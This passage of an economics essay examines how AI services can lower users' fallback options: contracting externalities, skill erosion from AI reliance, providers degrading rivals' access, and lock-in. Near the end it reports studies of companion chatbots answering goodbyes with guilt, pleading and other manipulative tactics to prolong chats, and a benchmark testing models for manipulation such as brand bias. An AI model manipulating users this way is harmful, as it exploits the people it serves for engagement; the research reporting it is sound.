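Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, traces the inefficiency to a single term in the mediator's profit. Suppose the mediator publicly commits to a separate offer for each principal, and all of them answer at the same time. In the equilibrium the mediator likes best, everyone who gets a real offer accepts it. Each principal ends up with exactly what it would get by refusing while the others accept, and the mediator keeps the rest:

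mediator's profit = total surplus − Σ u_i(0, x_−i).

Here total surplus includes the mediator's as well as the principals', x_−i lists the other principals' dealings with the mediator, and the 0 means that principal i has none. The sum therefore adds up the principals' fallbacks. If no fallback depends on what others sign, the mediator can't change that sum, so it earns most by maximizing total surplus. If fallbacks do depend on what others sign, the mediator can also earn more by choosing contracts that lower them. Each unit cut from the sum is worth one unit to the mediator (a shadow price of 1), so it will give up some total surplus to lower the fallbacks.

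The mediator has to compensate principals who have signed for any harm the contracts do them, which gives it a reason to limit that harm. But it saves money when the contracts hurt principals who refuse to sign.

The three firms show the effect clearly. The table gives the result of signing different numbers of them with simultaneous public offers.

| Firms signed | What each signed firm could get by refusing alone | Mediator's profit | Total for firms and mediator |
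|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The mediator signs all three and pays each of them 1, although the total would be highest if it signed nobody.

Segal proves more generally that when signing hurts those outside, the mediator does at least as much business as is efficient, and often more, while when signing helps them, it does at most the efficient amount. The proof requires that total surplus depend only on the total amount of business and that everyone's dealings come in the same increments. Segal's counterexample with two principals shows that these results can reverse without such conditions.

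One of his applications is much like a market for software. An established seller offers buyers contracts that forbid them to buy from a rival. The rival has economies of scale, so each buyer who signs makes it less likely to enter the market and reduces the other buyers' chance of a competitive price. If the rival needs at least two buyers who haven't signed, a buyer who expects all the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, so she will sign without compensation.

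#### The harshest punishment

Segal next allows the mediator to make each principal's deal depend on which principals accept. The mediator then does best by bringing about the efficient outcome while threatening anyone who refuses with the worst treatment available. Where signing hurts outsiders, this means doing as much business as possible with everyone else.

The efficient outcome for the three firms is that nobody joins, so this scheme amounts to a protection racket. Each firm pays the mediator 2 to sign nobody. If one firm refuses, the mediator signs the other two and leaves the refuser with 1. A firm that pays also ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, so all three pay. The mediator collects 6 without providing any service. The outcome is still efficient, with a total of 9, but the firms keep only 3 of it.

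The threat works only if each firm's answer is decisive, which is hard to believe with a million users. Segal models this by giving every principal a small chance of failing to answer, perhaps because the message gets lost. If the number of principals grows fast enough that the expected number of lost answers keeps rising, the mediator can no longer make its threat depend on one person's refusal. In the limit, each principal takes the overall outcome as given, and the ordinary inefficiency returns. This limit seems to describe a mass-market AI service better. No single user can save a forum by refusing to join, so the mediator only has to offer her as much as she would get by refusing when nearly everyone else has joined.

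### Fallbacks that others can't touch

Some fallbacks don't depend on other people's choices. If B's office manager is on a long contract, B can rely on her however many other offices use AI schedulers. In *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (Bloch and Gomes, 2004), an outside option is *pure* if its value doesn't depend on what the other players do. Bloch and Gomes ask when negotiations among several players end in an efficient agreement. In each round of their model, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a set of payments, and afterwards each player can stay in the negotiations or leave for good. They assume that an agreement that includes everybody produces the most.

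Bloch and Gomes find that with pure outside options and very patient players, every equilibrium without coordination failures is efficient, provided that strategies depend only on the current state of the negotiations. A player tempted to leave can always wait another round without losing her outside option, and she may then get to propose the full agreement and keep the value that leaving early would have destroyed.

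Waiting is riskier for a player when the others can change what that player would get by leaving. In a three-player example, Bloch and Gomes find that every equilibrium is inefficient. Two players make a deal first because this puts the third at a large disadvantage, and a player may then leave before all three reach an agreement.

However, a mediator can still weaken some principals by signing others first, even when outside options are pure. Bloch and Gomes also apply their model to Segal's setting, with pure outside options but contracts that hurt principals who have not yet signed. All the principals still sign, but in two steps. The mediator first signs some of them to reduce the opportunities of the rest, then signs the rest. If the contracts instead help principals who have not signed, the mediator signs everyone at once.

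### Everyone agrees and everyone loses

A mediator can therefore satisfy every participation constraint and still leave the group worse off than if nobody had joined. The three firms went from 9 to 6 when they didn't look ahead, and to 5 when they did. The constraint compares each principal's payoff with what it would get if it left and nobody else changed their choice, not with what it would get if nobody had joined.

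*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both comparisons, with real money at stake, among more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give up the app for four weeks while their classmates kept using it, but they would have paid an average of $24 to switch it off for all participants on their campus, themselves included. Being the only one off TikTok was therefore about $79 worse for the average user than having nobody on it ($55 plus $24). Under a participation constraint based on the current fallback, TikTok would have counted as a benefit of $55 per user.

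There was no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of respondents wished out of existence. The gap for Instagram was smaller but in the same direction. Users wanted $47 to quit alone but would pay $6 to have it gone from campus. Students are unusually heavy users of social media, and a campus is only one setting, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other groups. Fear of missing out also isn't quite the same as losing a trading partner. Still, 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to be rid of it, which is direct evidence that users make non-users worse off.

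Poverty can produce the same pattern with much higher stakes. Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, argues that labourers often enter bondage voluntarily because they have no better option, and that the availability of bonded-labour contracts may be why no better option exists. A ban can then help the labourers who would have chosen bondage, by encouraging other options to develop.

A group can also end up worse off without anyone's fallback getting worse. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Plotkin (2026) models a case in which people adopt generative AI because it helps each of them, but their combined use makes the AI worse. Protecting fallbacks wouldn't prevent this kind of loss.

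### Would bargaining together help?

If Ash, Birch and Cedar bargain collectively, their joint fallback is 9. The harmful service earns the mediator only 7.2, which can't match that, so the firms keep trading directly. The useful service earns 10.5, so it can go ahead, and the firms get at least 9 instead of 3. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) suggests consumer groups or unions for a related problem, in which one person's data reveals something about others, so each person sells their data too cheaply.

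But the group has to stay united. The looking-ahead mediator earns 2.2 after paying Ash 3, so it could raise its offer to Ash as high as 5.2. Birch and Cedar would lose 4 between them if Ash signed, so they could outbid the mediator by paying Ash to refuse, but each would prefer the other to pay. A binding agreement made before the mediator arrives avoids this problem.

Making the offers simultaneously doesn't guarantee that the firms will refuse. If the mediator offers 1 to each firm at the same time, each firm does what it expects the others to do, so there is one equilibrium in which they all accept and another in which they all refuse and keep 3. Segal mentions a similar finding from his work with Michael Whinston on exclusive contracts. When buyers respond one after another, the only outcome may be that the seller locks them all in without paying them. When they respond simultaneously,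 there is also an equilibrium in which they all refuse, which every buyer prefers.

The mediator can eliminate that better equilibrium by treating the firms unequally. It simultaneously offers Ash slightly more than 3, Birch slightly more than 2 and Cedar slightly more than 1. Ash accepts regardless of what the others do. Birch can predict this, so it accepts too, and Cedar accepts because it can predict both. The total cost is just over 6, the same as signing short-sighted firms one at a time, even though these firms are not short-sighted. This is the "divide-and-conquer" principle. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Winter found that the cheapest team incentive scheme that rules out bad equilibria can likewise discriminate, even between identical workers.

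A rule that the mediator must offer every firm the same terms would block that strategy. If the common offer is below 3, joint refusal is still an equilibrium, and the best one for the firms. Offering 3 to every firm would cost 9, which the mediator can't afford. So simultaneous offers protect these firms if the terms are equal and the firms can coordinate on refusing. Genicot and Ray's principals can also coordinate, but they face unequal offers and lose.

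Private offers may also help the firms. A public promise to Ash helps the mediator because Birch and Cedar can see it. If each firm sees only its own offer and believes the others are staying out, it will want 3 to sign, which is more than the mediator can profitably offer. Every firm accepting at a price of 1 is also an equilibrium, so secrecy makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Segal shows that private offers can produce a larger total surplus than public ones when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, as with exclusive contracts. He concludes that legal limits on the offering party's power to commit itself could be beneficial in such cases.

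The firms could also insist that no contract takes effect unless all three sign. A refusal would then leave everyone outside, so each firm's fallback would return to 3. The drawback is that a single objector could block an improvement, as with the French villages' drainage schemes. The same clause works against principals if signing helps outsiders, because the harshest punishment for refusing is then to do no business with anyone. Segal shows that a mediator can carry out this punishment by requiring unanimous acceptance.

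These defences all assume that the people affected can find each other and take part. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a platform that can sign contracts with its major content creators but not with its ordinary users, who are too numerous and come and go too quickly. Such people would be hard to organise into a bargaining group for the same reasons.

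## How does relying on an AI service lower the fallback?

B's fallback of 4 depended on a competent office manager. Suppose she keeps her job, but the scheduler takes over all the scheduling. After a year she may be slow at untangling a double booking, and B would then get less than 4 without the scheduler. B's own use of the service would be enough to lower its fallback, even if nobody interfered with the manager and no other office signed up.

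Renaud Lambiotte models this process for a whole population in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. In the model, people can come to rely on AI and stay reliant even though they would all earn more if they had kept their skills.

### Lambiotte's model

Each worker does a task either alone or with AI. A worker with skill s, a number between 0 and 1, earns s alone. With AI, every worker earns b, whatever their skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance:

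ds/dt = λ(1 − s) when working alone,

ds/dt = −λs when relying on AI.

The number λ sets how fast skills adapt. In Lambiotte's illustration, they adapt over about five weeks, so an expert who relies on AI for that long keeps 37% of the original skill, and a complete beginner who practises for that long reaches 63%. That is fast, but perhaps not implausibly so. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), which presents a closely related model, cites earlier studies that imply half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills.

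Workers choose how to work by imitation. About once a week, in the same illustration, a worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the worker copies them with probability

1/2 + (β/2) × (colleague's earnings − own earnings).

Lambiotte sets β to 0.8, so an AI user who earns 0.6 and sees an expert earning 1 will switch with probability 0.66. But copying the expert's way of working doesn't give the user the expert's skill. If the user's own skill has faded to 0.1, switching cuts their earnings from 0.6 to 0.1.

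Let x be the share of workers who use AI, m the average skill of those who work alone, and λ_R the rate at which workers reconsider. Then

dx/dt = λ_R β x(1 − x)(b − m).

AI use spreads when the payoff from using AI, b, exceeds the average payoff of unaided workers, m. In a population of experts m is 1, so experts adopt AI only if b exceeds 1.

Now suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that nobody has any skill left. One worker, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, goes back to working alone. The holdout earns almost nothing at first. Practice raises their earnings, but they may give up and return to AI at any time, and every colleague who follows them also starts from zero. Working alone spreads only if the average holdout converts more than one colleague before giving up. If s̄ is a holdout's average skill over the time they hold out, the average number of converts is

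[1 + β(s̄ − b)] / [1 + β(b − s̄)],

which is above 1 exactly when s̄ is above b. To lose its users, AI must therefore pay less than a half-retrained beginner earns, which is much less than an expert earns.

How much skill holdouts regain depends on the ratio ρ = 2λ/λ_R, which compares how fast skills change with how often people change their way of working. At ρ = 0.4, most holdouts give up early, and the threshold for return is b = 0.32. If people relearned twice as fast, the threshold would be 0.49. Lambiotte checked the 0.32 figure by simulating 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users with no skill. The holdouts' chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

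| What AI pays (b) | Experts working alone | AI users who have lost their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Keep working alone | Return to working alone |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | Keep working alone | Keep relying on AI |
| Above 1 | Adopt AI | Keep relying on AI |

When workers earn b = 0.6 with AI, experts turn it down because they earn 1 without it. Workers who have lost their skill accept it because they would now earn nothing alone. Measured against their current fallback, AI counts as a gain of 0.6 for each of these workers, although each earns 0.4 less than an expert working alone.

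This trap depends on workers not looking ahead. Anyone who compared earning 0.6 indefinitely with a few months of low earnings followed by nearly 1 would retrain. The workers in Lambiotte's model copy whatever pays now, and Lambiotte leaves forward-looking decisions to later work. The model also wasn't calibrated against data, so 0.32 isn't an estimate for any real profession.

### A period of low prices

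A low price raises b because the worker keeps more of the value of AI-assisted work. Lambiotte tests whether a temporary rise in b can leave lasting dependence. In the test, workers choose at random 2% of the times they reconsider, because a population made up only of experts would have no AI user to copy. With these random choices, both outcomes are stable only when b is between 0.48 and 0.82, a narrower range than without them.

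The simulated population starts with b at 0.6 and few AI users. Lambiotte temporarily raises b to 1.2, then restores it to 0.6, and counts a population as still reliant on AI if more than half its workers use it 400 time units later. When the rise lasts 15 units, every population returns to working mostly alone. When it lasts 16 units, 30% of populations stay reliant, and at 17 or more, all of them do. If a time unit is a week, 17 units is about four months. Random fluctuations would eventually end the reliance even in these populations.

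The model has no provider, but a provider's fee is easy to add. Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 1.2 before the fee. A fee of 0.6 leaves workers 0.6, so few of them sign up. If the provider waives the fee for 17 weeks and then restores it, most workers start using AI and keep paying for it. Without the free period, the provider would have to keep the fee below 0.38 to get them to sign up. Once they have lost their skill, it can charge up to about 0.72 before they leave.

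According to Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google initially charged artificially low flat rates to gain users and market share. This practice is common in many industries and isn't evidence that the providers wanted anyone to lose a skill. Low prices could also last. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The article adds that models people can run on their own hardware limit what any vendor can charge for the same capability. If so, workers may come to depend on AI in general without depending on one provider.

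### What weakens the trap

In Lambiotte's model, slower skill loss doesn't make a return easier. It changes neither threshold, because a holdout who starts with no skill is affected only by the speed of relearning. Slower loss does help to prevent dependence. If AI users lose skill at a quarter of the original speed, a temporary offer has to last about 37 time units to trap them, compared with 16. Training for people who go back to working alone would raise the threshold for return. The two thresholds meet at 1 only if AI use causes no skill loss at all.

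The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte compares populations with the same average skill in which 70% of people use AI. They return to independent work when the people working alone hold most of the skill, but everyone ends up on AI when AI users hold most of it. A unit of skill counts for about three times as much in someone who works alone as in an AI user, whose skill is still fading. An office that wants to keep its fallback would therefore do better to have one person schedule by hand than to rely on everyone's memory of how it used to work.

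The trap also weakens if AI-assisted work is worth more when the worker is skilled, because a worker who keeps practising then earns more with AI too. In one version of the model, the range of b in which both outcomes are stable narrows from a width of 0.24 to 0.05 when each unit of skill adds 0.4 to what a worker earns with AI.

As more people use similar AI tools, their work becomes more alike and may lose value, which makes unaided work relatively more attractive. Frigerio and colleagues find that the population can get stuck relying on AI only if skill loss outweighs this crowding effect. More varied AI output, which most people would welcome, can make widespread reliance harder to reverse by weakening this effect.

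Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, get a similar trap with a single learner and nobody to imitate. The learner hands a share p of tasks to AI. Skill grows through practice on the remaining tasks and decays on those the AI does. If p is fixed, skill always settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp),

where Δ measures the strength of the decay. With Δ = 2 and half the tasks delegated, skill ends at one third wherever it began. If the learner instead delegates more whenever the AI does better, there are two possible endings, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. A small difference at the start can decide which occurs. A better AI makes the bad ending more likely, as it outperforms the learner for longer. So a fixed quota of unaided work removes the trap but not the skill loss. Huang and Vishnoi report that the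 two endings persist even if the learner picks up something from watching the AI.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how hard to work and let AI assistance replace some of their effort. If skill is fixed and the AI is reliable, more assistance always raises productivity. But if effort also builds skill, workers who get more help try less and learn less, and their long-run productivity can end up lower than with less help. Unreliable AI can cause a similar decline without any skill loss. Aouad and colleagues suggest remedial training, or making workers put in some effort before the AI helps.

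### How much skill do people lose?

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

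The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The 17-point difference is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and the AI group wasn't significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores were between 24% and 39% in the three patterns with the least independent thinking, and between 65% and 86% in the three where people asked for explanations or otherwise stayed engaged. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, only the overall difference is causal. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

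These developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, so their fallback rose less than it would have without AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. The tests came soon after the help, so they can't show how long the effect lasts, but a chess-training experiment gives some indication. Students who could get AI help on demand learned less, and the gap was still there weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

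Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object. The trial also varied the penalty for asking, deducting either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. The final phase had no AI.

| Condition | Average requests | Gain in unaided performance (correct objects per minute) |
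|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern is consistent with low prices encouraging dependence, but the evidence is weak. The differences in requests and gains between the cheap-help group and its comparison group pass only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). The three groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-help group was slower. Everyone also improved, so again the AI users gained less skill rather than losing what they had. How often people asked for help didn't predict their progress once Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability and time spent working alone on each puzzle.

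B's office manager already knows her job, so studies of experienced professionals are more relevant to her. Lambiotte cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that reported deskilling among experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine patients internally with a camera) after routine AI assistance with colonoscopies. The study covered several centres but was observational, so other changes at those centres could account for some of the decline. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) mentions a year-long study of cancer specialists that found early productivity gains alongside a gradual decline in expert judgement.

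AI use can also improve learning. In decision-making experiments described by Frigerio and colleagues, participants learned from AI explanations when the decision was left to them. When the AI recommended an answer, they made better decisions at the time but learned less. Aouad and colleagues cite classroom studies in which AI improved learning, particularly by supplying personalised examples, and note that AI tutoring may help most where human tutors are scarce. The same model could probably power an assistant that only explains or one that recommends answers, so skill loss depends partly on product design.

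### When does dependence become an incentive?

Loss of skill doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Satellite navigation may weaken drivers' spatial memory, but its makers could have been trying only to get people to the right address. Liu, Christian and colleagues describe current assistants as optimised for instant, complete answers, which could produce dependence as a by-product. The incentive problem arises if a provider can choose between a design that preserves users' skills and one that doesn't, and earns more from the second.

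Suppose a provider can design its service either to do the whole job or to ask the user to attempt each task before it helps. Either design is worth 10 a year to a user whose fallback is worth 4. After a year, her fallback has dropped to 2 under the first design and is still 4 under the second. If the provider makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, it collects 6 in the first year with either design. In the second year it can charge 8 if she has lost her skill but only 6 if she has kept it, so the first design earns it 2 more over the two years.

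A user who foresaw this wouldn't pay 6 in the first year. She would get 4 + 4 = 8 by refusing both years. If she joins, she will be left with 2 in the second year, so she needs 6 in the first to match that total and will pay at most 4. The provider then earns 4 + 8 = 12, the same as under the second design. The extra profit depends on users who don't foresee the loss, can't tell which design they are buying, or can't resist the easier one.

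Such users seem fairly common. Wu and colleagues found that people did better with AI than they later did without it, so a user who judges herself by her assisted work will probably overrate her fallback. The chess students knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they still used it when a position was hard.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can either learn by doing a project or hand it to AI. If she has no self-control problem, access to AI can't leave her worse off, because she can always decline it. If resisting temptation takes effort, AI can make her worse off even when she doesn't use it, because she has to keep resisting. However, some researchers in the model would stay unskilled without AI because skill brings its own temptations, and AI can make staying unskilled unattractive enough that they decide to learn.

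Competition also limits the provider's gain. Skill erosion raises the fee only if the user's own skill is her best alternative. If she could switch to a cheap rival, forgetting how to do the job wouldn't lower her fallback, though trouble moving her data might. And if the design that does the whole job were worth 12 instead of 10, the provider would have a good reason to build it unrelated to skill, and users might be right to prefer it. It would be stronger evidence of a bad incentive if users valued a skill-preserving design just as much and the provider dropped it because it expected that design to make leaving easier.

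Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI companies have no apparent economic incentive to address deskilling. This is a weaker claim than that companies profit from it, but a lack of incentive may be enough to leave the problem unaddressed. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. They propose assistants that prompt users to remember and reflect, as well as public information campaigns and regulation.

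In existing models, someone other than a profit-seeking AI provider decides how much of a worker's skill to preserve. In Caosun and Aral's model, whoever controls the worker's AI use weighs output now against skill later. In one illustrative setting, a decision-maker who fully understands the trade-off hands 12.5% of the work to AI. Output rises from 1 to about 1.11, then settles at about 0.98 as the worker's skill declines, but the early gains make this worthwhile for the decision-maker. A manager will accept too much skill loss if they are short-sighted or ignore what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere, which is part of the worker's fallback. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the decision-maker is also an employer. Keeping a weaker worker involved reduces the firm's output today but builds skill through practice, so a profit-maximising firm may give up some output to provide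 that practice. An AI provider that doesn't employ the worker lacks this reason to preserve their skill.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because the algorithm's designer chooses between advice suited to what the user knows now and advice that helps the user learn. But the designer wants accurate decisions and charges no fee. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) has a profit-seeking provider that sets the price of each AI product and a ceiling on its autonomy. The provider may even profit from limiting how much work the AI can do, but this is because users differ in how ready they are to delegate, which they know and the provider doesn't, not because of any effect on their skill.

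No published model appears to let a profit-seeking provider choose how much of its users' skill to preserve. The two-year example shows the direction of the incentive, but the incentive's size in a real market would depend on how many users look ahead and how good rival services are.

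## Do providers make alternatives worse or leaving harder?

Deliberate conduct, such as cutting off a rival's access to customers, is better evidence of whether providers act on the incentive than a loss of skills, which can happen without anyone wanting it.

Suppose B's best alternative to the scheduler is now a rival scheduler instead of an office manager. The rival is worth 5 to B, less 1 for switching, so B's fallback is still 4. The provider could lower that figure by making the rival worse or by making switching harder. It could also persuade B that the rival is worth only 3. B's true fallback would stay at 4, but B would act as if it were 2, and an auditor who relied on B's own estimate would approve plan X.

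### Giving rivals a worse service

A company that sells access to an AI model often runs applications of its own, so some of its customers are also its competitors. Cursor and Windsurf, for example, use Anthropic's models in programming tools that compete with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company in this position, which can slow down its rivals' requests or withhold features from them without changing its prices. Economists call this *vertical foreclosure*, which means using control over something rivals need to weaken them in another market.

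In the model, an application's quality is α times the quality of the AI service behind it, plus (1 − α) times the developer's own effort. The company picks one level of service for its own application and another for its rivals, who are all alike. The difference between the two levels is

gap = (1/γ) × {α m S [(1 − S) + s] − pρη/q}.

Here S is the market share of the company's own application, m is its profit margin, and s is each rival's share. Rivals pay p for access and get service of quality q. A rival takes part with probability ρ, and η measures how strongly that probability responds to quality. A higher γ means good service costs more to supply.

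The market-share term is the company's gain from attracting users. The subtracted term is the access revenue it loses when badly served rivals close down or buy elsewhere. Discrimination therefore pays more when the AI service matters a lot to the finished product and the company's own application is very profitable, and less when access is expensive or rivals can leave easily. Worse service also gives a rival less reason to improve its own product, which leaves B, who has never bought model access, with a worse scheduler to fall back on.

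But a gap in quality doesn't prove that the company is holding its rivals back. In the formula, (1 − S) comes from improving the company's own application and s comes from worsening a rival's. If 20 equal rivals share the rest of the market, s is a twentieth of (1 − S), so only 1/21 of the gain comes from worsening a given rival's service and the rest comes from ordinary product improvement. If a single rival holds the rest of the market, half of the gain comes from worsening its service. A regulator would need to know what service the rivals would have received if the company had no application of its own.

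Besanson also applies the model to real companies and puts the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the Google figure doesn't follow from the formula. With Besanson's inputs for Google (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4, γ of 1 and 20 rivals), the gap can't exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares are.

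Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, so it would lose a lot by serving them badly to promote its consumer chatbot. Discrimination against rivals that use its models is more likely in programming tools, because Claude Code already has about 54% of that market. Besanson reports no public evidence of preferential treatment as of April 2026, and proposes checking for it by comparing Claude Code's speed, features and usable context with what rival tools get from the same models.

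Companies can also keep their best model from most customers. In April 2026, only about 12 partners had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong at cybersecurity. In Besanson's model, withholding a better AI from rivals is profitable, and competition among weaker AIs doesn't erode the advantage. But Besanson accepts that a restricted release can benefit society if the AI is dangerous. A cautious company and a predatory one might publish the same list of partners, so it is hard to infer intent from the restriction alone.

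### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

The clearest documented dispute is over AI providers' access to WhatsApp users. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), by the EU's competition commissioner. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had changed its terms for business customers in October 2025. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the new terms restricted providers whose main service was AI. Meta's own assistant remained available in WhatsApp.

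The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee, but Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. The investigation has no deadline.

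Meta complains that the European Commission's interim order lets OpenAI and other giants use WhatsApp Business for free while ordinary European companies pay for it. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out.

Meta excluded its rivals on purpose, since it wrote the exclusion into its terms. Its motive is harder to establish. A general limit on messages would have dealt with heavy traffic without singling out AI assistants, which makes the technical explanation less convincing, but the Commission's view is only provisional.

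The harm to users also varies. ChatGPT got no worse, and anyone willing to open a separate app could still use it, so for most people Meta made an alternative harder to reach. A small assistant that finds most of its users through WhatsApp could go out of business, and users would then lose that alternative entirely. Ribera cited the risk that companies would have to leave the market as a reason to act before the investigation had finished.

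### What stays behind when a user leaves

After two years, B's scheduler has a long record of who prefers mornings and which meetings can move. A rival would start without that record. If each month of use makes switching harder and so lowers the value of B's fallback by 0.1, that value falls from 4 to 2 in 20 months, even though the rival's service hasn't gotten worse.

A customer would have to rebuild more than memory. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, also lists the permissions and workflows that companies set up for AI agents, connections to outside applications, and prompts and tests tailored to one model's behavior. Some of this work is unavoidable. B should have to give a new scheduler permission to read its calendar, for example, because a permission that moved automatically would be a security risk. Besanson notes that software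 between a company and several model suppliers can make it easier to switch suppliers, although it helps less if a product relies on features that only one model has.

Stored records can also give a provider an advantage in a dispute with a user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who disputes a refused loan or a change to a subscription. The provider quotes from old conversations, and the user has no comparable record to check the quotes against. The paper suggests that tools for seeing and deleting stored memories, and laws that let people take their data elsewhere, would reduce the imbalance. It is a conceptual framework without data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

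A scheduler that remembers B's preferences is a better scheduler, so memory alone isn't evidence that the provider plans to trap anybody. Refusing to let B export a readable copy of its history is stronger evidence, because providing the copy would leave the service just as useful to B. The provider might still have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as protecting other people mentioned in the records.

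### Goodbyes in companion apps

Some chatbots make it harder to end even a single conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) tested six companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. In 200 conversations per app, the researchers exchanged four messages with the chatbot, sent an ordinary goodbye, and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

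The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no such replies. The 37% in the paper's abstract excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%. Even at the lower rate, such replies could affect many people, since Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then stop or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

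| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

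The paper's claim that manipulation increases engagement "by up to 14x" is based on the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages, which amounts to less than a minute and a half of extra time. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. About three-quarters of those who replied to a manipulative message repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, the hint worked about as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

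Pleading and pretend restraint made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the hint, which was the most effective tactic, made no significant difference. Users have some defence against the hint, since curiosity is less likely to make them stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

The experiments are good causal evidence about leaving a conversation, but they don't measure whether anyone kept a subscription for longer, which would matter more for a fallback. They also can't show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues take the result for Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, but Flourish is one app and differs from the others in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, so a clingy reply might have been part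 of the role. Company records showing that somebody kept the replies because they increased usage would be much stronger evidence of intent.

### Beliefs about rivals

When a user asks a chatbot which chatbot is best, its developer has a stake in the answer. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three language models judged the answers, in some cases including their own. One of the six categories was *brand bias*, making the developer's company or products look better than the competition.

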